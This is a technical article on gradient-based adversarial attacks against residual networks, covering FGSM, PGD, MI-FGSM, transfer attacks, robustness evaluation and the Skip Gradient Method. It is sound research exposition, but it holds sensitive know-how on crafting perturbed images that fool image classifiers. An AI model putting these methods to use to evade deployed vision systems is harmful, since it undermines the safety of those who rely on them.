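# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on residual networks, and how architecture affects their success

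## Gradient attacks and residual networks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed within a small, fixed limit so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They found the change by following the gradient, the set of derivatives that measure how the model's error responds to each pixel.

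The gradient used in these attacks passes backwards through the network, so its path depends on the network's architecture. A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, and the gradient can return either along this shortcut or through the layers. Attackers have learned to favour one path over the other, and designers have changed the blocks to make attacks fail more often.

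### The budget and the gradient step

The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, ε. Most of the experiments use the L∞ norm, under which ε is the most that any single pixel value may move. On the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 means eight steps up or down for every value in the image. If $g_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$, and the model correctly assigns $x$ to class $y$, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

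$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

To find one, an attacker looks inside the budget for a point where the loss $L$ is high. The loss measures the model's error on an input; for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does so in one step:

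$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

A two-pixel example shows how FGSM works. A linear classifier computes the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ and answers "A" when $s$ is positive and "B" when it is negative. The image $x = (0.7,\,0.4)$ belongs to A, and the classifier labels it correctly because its score is $1.4 - 1.2 = 0.2$. The gradient of the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, with respect to the pixels is about $(-0.90,\ 1.35)$. FGSM keeps only the signs, $(-1,\,+1)$, and with a budget of 0.1 it moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its sign. The resulting image, $x' = (0.6,\,0.5)$, has a score of $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$, so the classifier answers B.

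The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1\times(2+3)$. No other change within the budget lowers it further. For instance, raising both pixels by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.1 and leaves the answer at A.

The damage grows with the number of pixels. If an input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score can shift by $\varepsilon m n$ even though no single value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why tiny perturbations do so much harm when inputs are high-dimensional. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

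For a linear classifier FGSM is exact. A deep network is linear only approximately and only nearby, so the direction that looked best at $x$ may be a poor one at the far edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point inside the budget. When they restarted it from 100,000 such points around the same image, the runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher losses.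 I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, is closely related but starts from the unaltered image and commonly sets α to ε divided by the number of steps.

### Attacks with and without access

Everything above assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients. Some black-box methods estimate a gradient by sending the target many altered images and observing its outputs, but *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that making so many queries is slow and may reveal the attack.

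The alternative needs no queries. The attacker takes a surrogate model, any network whose gradients are at hand, computes the perturbation on it as if in a white-box attack, and presents the result to the target. This works as often as it does because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, at least on the common explanation. Transferability is the name for how often adversarial examples from a surrogate also fool a target. (A *targeted* attack is something else: one that aims at a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.)

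An attack that is strong on the surrogate may not be strong on the target. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), I-FGSM easily beat FGSM on the surrogate but did worse than FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairings of a surrogate with a different target. The paper attributes this to the iterations overfitting the surrogate. Its remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x L/\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, and steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and accumulating them is meant to help the search get past poor local maxima.

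The table gives the success rates, in percent, of untargeted attacks computed on a 152-layer residual network. The other three columns give the results for target models of the Inception family.

| Attack | ResNet-152 (white-box) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.9 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 27.5 |
| I-FGSM | 98.6 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 98.5 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 |

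The two iterative attacks have success rates within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on the surrogate, but one succeeds twice as often as the other on Inception-v3. An attack's white-box success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it transfers.

The attack success rate in such tables is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of transfer attacks, write it for a set $\mathcal A$ of adversarial examples as

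$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{x'_i\in\mathcal A}\mathbb 1\big(f(x'_i)\neq y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the target and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. One catch is that the formula credits the attack with images that the target would have got wrong anyway, unless the experimenters remove those first. Rates from papers that chose their images or budgets differently are therefore hard to compare.

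### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Work on defences usually reports how often the model is right, rather than how often the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so a weak attack can leave it high even when the model is vulnerable.

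The main defence is adversarial training, which computes adversarial examples against the model while it trains and fits the model to those. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimisation over the weights θ with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum. FGSM takes less computation, but at the larger perturbation budgets tested, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD.

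Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, used residual networks and a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and 20 steps of white-box PGD brought it down to 45.8%. (These are figures from 2017, and later methods have improved on them.) Under seven steps of PGD the result depended heavily on where the gradients came from:

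- the network itself: 50.0% robust accuracy
- an independently trained copy, also adversarially trained: 64.2%
- a copy trained only on unaltered images: 86.0%, hardly below the clean figure

So the same target looks fragile or almost untouched according to the surrogate, even when the architecture never changes.

PGD can also fail on a model that isn't robust. If the model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may lie well within the budget. This is called gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attacker and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence with this problem. Dividing its output scores by a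 constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made PGD work again.

Their test suite, AutoAttack, guards against such failures by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third is FAB, another white-box attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and so is unaffected by gradient masking. Across more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Any defence tested with PGD alone, including a new architecture, therefore deserves some suspicion.

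### The residual block

Residual networks were designed to solve a problem with training deep networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The deeper network had a higher validation error (28.54% against 27.94%) and also a higher training error, which rules out overfitting as the cause. A 34-layer network could in principle match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the additional layers pass their input through unchanged, but the training procedure did not find that solution.

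Their answer was to make "unchanged" the starting point. If $z$ is the input of a block and $f$ the function that its layers compute, the block returns

$$z + f(z).$$

The identity shortcut, or skip connection, carries $z$ to the addition, and the layers that compute $f$ form the residual branch. To pass its input through, a block only has to drive $f$ towards zero, which should be easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its input. With shortcuts, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer network with shortcuts. The team then trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

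The shortcut may not help by preventing vanishing gradients, meaning gradients that shrink to nothing as they pass back through the network. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) reports that gradients kept healthy sizes in its plain networks, which have no shortcuts, and argues that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why those networks were hard to train. It leaves the cause open.

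The gradient became the centre of the argument a few months later, in He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. If a block really computes $z + f(z)$, its derivative is $1 + f'(z)$, and the 1 lets the gradient return past the block whatever the weights are. (Multiplying these factors over many blocks splits the gradient into paths.) But the original block does not quite have this form. It applies a ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values by zero, after the addition:

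$$z_{l+1} = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(z_l + f_l(z_l)\big).$$

In the original residual block, a ReLU follows the addition and blocks the gradient wherever the sum is negative, including the gradient that would pass through the shortcut. The pre-activation block moves the normalisation and activation to the start of the residual branch, so nothing follows the addition and the shortcut is a true identity.

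This matters more in deeper networks. The change lowered test error on CIFAR-10 only from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers, but from 7.61% to 4.92% at 1001 layers. He and colleagues observed that in networks of moderate depth the sums are rarely negative after some training, so the ReLU seldom alters them. The formula $1 + f'(z)$ is therefore an approximation for an ordinary ResNet, though apparently a decent one.

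Training failed when every shortcut in the 110-layer network was multiplied by 0.5 and the branches were left unchanged. The network has 54 blocks, so a gradient that travels back only through the shortcuts is multiplied by $0.5^{54}$, which reduces it to less than $10^{-16}$ of its original size. An attacker who rescales gradients after training avoids this problem because the weights are already fixed.

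A few shortcuts are designed not to be identities. Between stages of a residual network, the image representation gets smaller and the number of channels grows, so a block's input and output have different shapes and cannot be added directly. A projection shortcut applies a small learned linear map $W_s$ to the input, which makes the block's output $W_s z + f(z)$. The gradient returning along the shortcut then passes through $W_s$. The CIFAR networks of He and colleagues have two such changes of shape, and their ImageNet networks have three.

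The number in a name like ResNet-50 is the number of layers in the network. Each residual branch has two layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and three in ResNet-50, 101 and 152. The three-layer branch, called a "bottleneck", narrows the representation, processes it and widens it again.

Several architectures related to the ResNet recur in the experiments. A wide residual network has more features in each block, and *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) defines a widening factor $k$ that multiplies their number. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was ten times wider than its basic version. DenseNet keeps skip connections but concatenates the outputs of earlier layers, where a ResNet adds them. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, which mixes information between patches, and with small fully connected networks. Each attention layer and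 each fully connected network sits on a residual branch with its own shortcut, so the block formula still applies.

### Good surrogates and hard targets

Adversarial examples can transfer better in one direction between two networks than in the other. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to compute examples on Inception-ResNet-v2, a hybrid with residual shortcuts, and 69.8% of them fooled Inception-v3. Only 48.0% of the examples computed on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2. One pair of networks cannot show that the shortcuts are responsible, but it does show that asking how vulnerable an architecture is combines the separate questions of which networks make good surrogates and which make hard targets.

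In a white-box attack, the same network is both surrogate and target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and may change how they are computed, for instance by scaling down the gradient that flows back through the residual branches, without changing the surrogate's predictions. The target only classifies the finished image. A design that only makes a network's gradients less useful to an attacker can therefore make the network a poor surrogate while leaving it vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks.

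## How the gradient divides among the paths of a residual network

The gradient can pass each block in two ways, so it has eight routes through a network of three blocks and about 18 quadrillion through one of 54. The chain rule gives each route's exact contribution. Which routes carry most of the gradient depends on the weights, so researchers have had to measure it.

### From a product to a sum over paths

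From here on, $L$ is the number of blocks and $\ell$ is the loss. Block $i$ turns its input $z_{i-1}$ into $z_i = z_{i-1} + f_i(z_{i-1})$. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of the residual branch at that input, meaning the matrix of derivatives of each output of $f_i$ with respect to each of its inputs. A small change $dz$ in the block's input then changes its output by $(I + J_i)\,dz$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the shortcut. Chaining the blocks together gives

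$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\,(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_1),$$

where the gradients are row vectors. Wu and colleagues start from the same product, with a 1 in place of $I$. The factors have to stay in this order because matrices generally do not commute. One more factor, the Jacobian of the layers before the first block, takes the gradient from $z_0$ to the pixels.

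Real networks need small corrections. A ReLU after the addition puts a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones in front of each factor, and a projection shortcut replaces $I$ with $W_s$. Neither changes the number of terms. For three blocks, the product multiplies out to

$$I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1.$$

Each of the eight terms corresponds to a path. The term $J_3J_1$, for instance, is the gradient that flows back through the branch of block 3, the shortcut past block 2 and the branch of block 1. The length of a path is the number of branches on it.

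In one dimension, the Jacobians are ordinary numbers. Take the branches $f_1(z) = 0.5z$, $f_2(z) = -0.2z$ and $f_3(z) = 0.4\max(0,\,z-1)$, with the input $z_0 = 1$. The first block returns 1.5, the second 1.2 and the third 1.28. The third branch receives 1.2, which is above its threshold of 1, so the branch derivatives are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and the derivative of the whole network is $1.5 \times 0.8 \times 1.4 = 1.68$. This derivative divides among the paths as follows.

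| Path length | Contributions of the paths | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.2, −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Most of the derivative comes from the shortest paths. Each of the three paths of length 2 makes a non-negligible contribution, but these contributions nearly cancel.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Every additional block doubles the number of paths, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$. A path of length $k$ goes through $k$ of the $L$ branches, so there are $\binom{L}{k}$ paths of that length. The lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean $L/2$. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, the mean length is 27, and more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 branches.

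These counts come from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They also measured how much gradient the paths carry. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole of a trained 54-block network. In the backward pass, they picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient only through the branches of those blocks and the shortcuts of the others, and recorded its size at the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each path length $k$. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially as paths got longer.

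To find the total gradient from paths of each length, Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient size per path by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A crude model shows why the peak lies well below the average length. Suppose every branch multiplies the gradient by the same number $a$. Paths of length $k$ then contribute $\binom{L}{k}a^k$ in total, and all paths together contribute $(1+a)^L$. The share of each length again follows a binomial distribution, now with mean $La/(1+a)$. With 54 blocks and $a = 0.25$, the mean is 10.8, close to the middle of the measured range. The number of paths grows with length up to 27, but each extra branch reduces a path's gradient by three quarters.

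A weakness of this measurement is that it adds up the magnitudes of the paths' gradients, which are vectors that can point in different directions and partly cancel. In the one-dimensional example, the magnitudes for paths of length 2 add up to 0.38, but the true sum is 0.02. The range of 5 to 17 is therefore based on the combined magnitude of the individual paths, and cancellation could change each length's share of the final gradient.

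Veit and colleagues tested whether the network needed its long paths for training. They trained a new network on CIFAR-10, using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch of images, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full model, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training does not need the long paths, but an attacker works with a finished network in which all the paths are present.

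The balance between short and long paths probably shifts during training. Batch normalisation is a layer that standardises the spread of values across a batch of images. At the start of training, it shrinks the residual branch relative to the shortcut by a factor on the order of the square root of the depth, according to *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020). A small residual branch makes $a$ small, so the gradient flows mainly through short paths.

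Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, used a model from physics to derive a peak path length of the form $a/(1+a)$ times the depth. Their counterpart of $a$ grows with the scale of the weights. Under a common initialisation it starts below 1, which puts the peak at less than half the depth, and they argue that training then raises it and shifts the peak towards longer paths. The derivation uses assumptions that they acknowledge do not hold in real networks, and their direct evidence on batch normalisation is a ten-layer network in which its scale parameters grew during training. The shift towards longer paths is still plausible, so a path distribution measured at one stage of training may not apply at another.

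### Gradients at neighbouring inputs

The path expansion holds at a single input, but an attack has to move. For a perturbation δ, the change in the loss is

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla\ell(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt,$$

which involves the gradient at every point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. FGSM uses only the first of these gradients, so its success depends on how similar the others are.

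In the three-block example, the third branch switches off when the input falls below about 0.83. At $z_0 = 0.8$ the derivative is 1.2, down from 1.68, because all four paths through that branch now contribute nothing to it. A wide network has thousands of such thresholds in each layer, and the effects of crossing them compound with depth.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how the gradient varies with the input in networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from each input to the next. In a plain 24-layer network, it looked like white noise, so its value at one input was almost useless for predicting its value at the next. The derivative of a 50-layer residual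 network was between these extremes, with neighbouring values still correlated.

Their theorems give rates for this decay, but only for "typical" pairs of inputs, where each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and a quarter of the neurons are active for both, as if the activations were coin flips. Inputs very close together share far more active neurons than that. The theorems therefore describe how gradients at two unrelated inputs lose their correlation, and the grid experiment is better evidence about neighbouring inputs.

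With standard random weights, a plain layer leaves the variance of the gradient unchanged but halves the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, because only half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. The correlation therefore halves at each layer. A shortcut adds 1 to both factors, so each residual block multiplies the variance by $1+1 = 2$ and the covariance by $1+\tfrac12 = \tfrac32$. The correlation is then multiplied by 3/4 at each block, so it still decays exponentially, but more slowly than in a plain network.

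Batch normalisation makes the larger difference. The outputs of a residual network grow with depth, so normalisation scales the later branches down more, and the correlation falls only as the inverse square root of the depth. Multiplying the branches by a constant $\beta$ below 1 slows the decay further. The last column of the table shows what these results imply for 100 layers.

| Network with random weights | Correlation after $L$ layers | At 100 layers |
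|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(1/2)^L$ | about $10^{-30}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | about $3\times10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$ | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$ | 0.7 |

(The estimate in the middle column is rough when β is small, and Balduzzi and colleagues give 0.7 from the exact expression.) Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. When the team computed gradients for 256 images, groups of similar images still had visibly related gradients in a 50-layer residual network with β = 0.1, but not in a plain network of that depth, even with batch normalisation.

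A gradient that changes slowly makes long steps more reliable for an attacker. It should also help MI-FGSM, because correlated gradients build up in its running sum while unrelated ones tend to cancel. Balduzzi and colleagues note that training methods with momentum also assume that gradients at nearby points are similar. These effects would make a residual network a better surrogate, but not an easier target in a transfer attack.

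But the link to attacks is an inference, since Balduzzi and colleagues ran none. They analyzed networks before training and expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, so their work leaves open how much of the gap between plain and residual networks remains in a fully trained surrogate.

### Do the paths behave like separate models?

An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of its paths. If that were right, computing a gradient on one residual network would in effect attack many shallower networks at once, which might explain why the resulting adversarial examples transfer well to other models.

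Their main evidence was that trained residual networks still work after losing a block. They removed the residual branch from one block of the 54-block network at a time, left the shortcut in place and tested the result without retraining. No single removal had a noticeable effect, except in the few blocks that change the shape of the representation. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no shortcuts, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet was about as resilient as the smaller one.

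Removing more blocks raised the error smoothly, as removing members from an ensemble would. With ten blocks removed, the error was around 20%, up from about 6% but far below the 90% of random guessing. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it put later transformations before earlier ones and created paths that had not existed in training.

Veit and colleagues attribute the resilience to the short paths, which carry most of the gradient and are the most likely to survive deletions. Deleting $d$ of $L$ blocks leaves a fraction $\binom{L-d}{k}/\binom{L}{k}$ of the paths of length $k$. Deleting 10 of 54 blocks therefore leaves 34% of the paths of length 5, 1.5% of those of length 17 and less than 0.04% of those of length 27.

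*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gave some support to the ensemble view by building networks with several parallel residual branches in each block. A 14-layer version with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. Parallel branches can therefore replace much of a network's depth with little loss of accuracy, at least down to a point, since an eight-layer version with 23 branches had an error of 7.37%. This does not show that the paths of the 110-layer network are independent.

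The surgery results have another possible explanation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that the blocks between two changes of shape all work on the same features, with the first making a rough estimate and the rest refining it. Removing or swapping the refining blocks would then do limited harm, because the next block would still receive the kind of input it was trained on. In a plain network, each layer produces a new representation, so removing a layer gives the next one an input it cannot use.

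Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared each block's output with the final output of its stage. In the first three of the four stages, the average difference was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block, as expected if the blocks make successive refinements. The fourth stage fit this pattern less well. Under both accounts, a network should tolerate missing blocks, so the deletion experiments cannot be used to distinguish between them.

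The mathematics does not settle it in favour of the ensemble either. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, present an explicit formula as proof of the ensemble view. They multiply every branch by a number λ and expand the output in powers of it:

$$z_L = z_0 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(z_0) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} f_j'(z_0)\,f_i(z_0) + \mathcal O(\lambda^3).$$

The number of terms at order $k$ is at least $\binom{L}{k}$, so adding depth enlarges the collection. But the second-order terms apply a linear approximation of $f_j$ to the output of $f_i$, whereas a real two-block path would compute $f_j(f_i(z_0))$. Higher-order terms involve further derivatives. Dherin and Munn acknowledge that the members share parameters, unlike those of a true ensemble. Their proof also relies on Taylor series, which need smoother branches than ReLU networks have.

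The gradient expansion avoids these complications because it is linear and evaluates each $J_i$ at the full network's activations. For the same reason, its paths are not independent. With three blocks, $J_3$ appears in four of the eight terms, and its value depends on the outputs of blocks 1 and 2.

Training makes the paths more dependent on one another. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) measured the Jacobian of each branch and computed the input directions that the branch amplifies most and the output directions in which the results point. In trained residual networks, these directions largely coincided, both within a branch and across branches at different depths. They did not align at initialisation, or between the layers of networks trained without shortcuts. In a trained residual network, later branches therefore tend to amplify the same changes as earlier ones. Terms such as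 $J_2J_1$ and $J_3J_1$ should then have much in common, which is hard to reconcile with an ensemble of separate models.

*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that a residual network is an ensemble. Yan, Chen and colleagues switched the branches of ImageNet-trained networks on and off in every combination, which gave 256 subnetworks for the eight blocks of ResNet-18 and 65,536 for the sixteen of ResNet-34. If these subnetworks formed an ensemble, averaging their outputs should roughly reproduce the full network's answer. The average matched the full network's top choice on 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34.

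To find out what does add up, Yan and colleagues assigned each set $S$ of branches an interaction, the part of the output that appears only when all the branches in $S$ are on. With $v(T)$ as the output when only the branches in $T$ are on, it is

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

In the three-block example, the output is 1.7 with branches 1 and 3 on, 1.5 with only branch 1, and 1 with only branch 3 or with none. The interaction of branches 1 and 3 is therefore $1.7 - 1.5 - 1 + 1 = 0.2$. The interactions of all eight sets of branches, including the empty set, add up to 1.28, the output of the full network. The interaction of all three branches is −0.12, whereas the gradient path through all three contributed −0.04, so the two decompositions measure different things.

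The total of the squared interactions was largest for sets of five branches in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, sets of up to three branches held only about 14% of the total. Predictions thus depend on many branches acting together. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so these totals are not shares of the output, and switching off most of a network produces activations unlike any in its training. The results do not contradict the gradient measurements of Veit and colleagues, because a network can combine many branches to make a prediction while its gradient at a given image comes mostly through short paths.

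Yan and colleagues also multiplied all the branches by a constant in the forward pass, without retraining. This moved the interactions towards smaller sets but changed the network's predictions. ResNet-18 kept its original top choice on 73.1% of images with a factor of 0.8, and on only 5.2% with a factor of 0.5. An attacker can instead scale only the gradient, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. A damping factor γ at each branch then multiplies the gradient along a path of length $k$ by $\gamma^k$.

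## The Skip Gradient Method: damping the residual branches

Wu and colleagues based an attack, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), on this weighting. It came from a small experiment in which they blocked some of the gradient's paths through a trained network and tested whether the resulting adversarial examples still fooled another network.

### Routing the gradient around the last blocks

Wu and colleagues attacked VGG19 using ResNet-18 as the surrogate, with both models trained on ImageNet. They changed only the backward pass through the last three of ResNet-18's eight blocks, sending the gradient through either the shortcut or the residual branch at each one. They then used the resulting gradient to run I-FGSM on 5,000 validation images, with ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

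Bypassing the last two branches raised the success rate against VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. The route through all three branches had the lowest success rate among those highlighted. The attack worked better even though it discarded correct information about the surrogate, presumably because that information was more about ResNet-18 than about image classifiers in general.

In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, a longer article that shares three authors with the original, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) add that the attack's success rate falls if all the gradient goes through the shortcuts. When the residual branches pass no gradient, the gradient from the last block reaches the early layers almost unchanged, apart from the projections where the representation changes shape. It then carries very little information about how the network turned the particular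 image into features.

### The damping factor

SGM keeps every route open and weakens the ones through the branches. Whenever the gradient passes back through a branch, the attacker multiplies it by a damping factor γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the notation used so far, the attacker replaces the gradient of the loss by

$$\tilde g = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\,(I+\gamma J_L)(I+\gamma J_{L-1})\cdots(I+\gamma J_1)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

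The last factor covers the layers before the first block. Setting γ = 1 restores the ordinary gradient. The rest of the attack is unchanged, so SGM can use the steps of FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM, and it adds almost no computation.

For three blocks, the product multiplies out to

$$I + \gamma(J_1+J_2+J_3) + \gamma^2(J_2J_1+J_3J_1+J_3J_2) + \gamma^3J_3J_2J_1,$$

so a path through $k$ branches has the weight $\gamma^k$. In the one-dimensional example, the paths of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 contributed 1, 0.7, 0.02 and −0.04 to a derivative of 1.68. With γ = 0.2 they contribute 1, 0.14, 0.0008 and −0.0003, and the derivative is 1.14. The path that uses only shortcuts now supplies 88% of the total, up from 60%.

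Damping the residual branches changes the balance between paths at each pixel, which can flip the derivative's sign. Shrinking the whole gradient would have no effect, because these attacks use only its signs. Suppose the pure shortcut path contributes 0.3 to the derivative for some pixel and the paths through one branch contribute −0.5 in total. The sum is −0.2, so PGD lowers the pixel's value. With γ = 0.2, the sum becomes $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so SGM raises it.

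In the crude model where every branch multiplies the gradient by the same number $a$, damping changes that factor to $\gamma a$. The mean path length, weighted by contribution, is then $L\gamma a/(1+\gamma a)$. The table uses this formula to show how strongly γ favours short paths in a network with 16 blocks, the number in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

| Damping factor γ | Mean path length, $a = 1$ | Mean path length, $a = 0.25$ |
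|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

When $\gamma = 0.2$, the pure shortcut path still supplies only about 5% of the gradient if $a = 1$, but 46% if $a = 0.25$. The second figure is uncomfortably close to the case where the whole gradient flows through the shortcuts and the attack becomes less effective. The right amount of damping should therefore depend on how much the branches already weaken the gradient.

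The method favours short paths, wherever their branches lie. In the expansion, a path with only one branch has the weight γ whether that branch is in the first block or the last. Wu and colleagues write that the reduction accumulates during backpropagation, so that the method reduces gradients from the lower layers' branches more often than those from higher ones. This is true of a path that goes through many branches, but not of paths with a single branch.

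### A direction that no loss function has

SGM does not change the forward pass. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also describes γ as appearing only in backpropagation. SGM therefore evaluates each $J_i$ at the activations of the undamped network.

Scaling the branches by γ in the forward pass as well would change the activations and therefore the Jacobians. In the three-block example at $z_0 = 0.9$, the third branch of the full network receives 1.08, which is above its threshold of 1, so SGM with γ = 0.2 computes $1.1\times0.96\times1.08 = 1.14$. If the forward pass were damped too, the third branch would receive 0.95 and switch off, and the derivative would be $1.1\times0.96 = 1.06$.

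In general, SGM does not follow the gradient of any function. To see why, write $g$ for the gradient that arrives at the output of a block. The damped block passes on

$$g(I+\gamma J) = (1-\gamma)\,g + \gamma\,g(I+J),$$

a weighted average of the gradient as it arrived and the gradient after correct backpropagation. Take a network with a single block and the loss $\tfrac12\|z+f(z)\|^2$. Then $g$ is $z+f(z)$, and the average adds a multiple of $z+f(z)$ to a multiple of a true gradient. The result can be the gradient of some function only if $z+f(z)$ is one itself, which requires the Jacobian of $f$ to be symmetric at every input. A trained branch has no reason to satisfy that.

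So an SGM step is not guaranteed to raise the surrogate's loss, let alone the target's. Whether it does in practice has to be tested.

### How much better the attacks transfer

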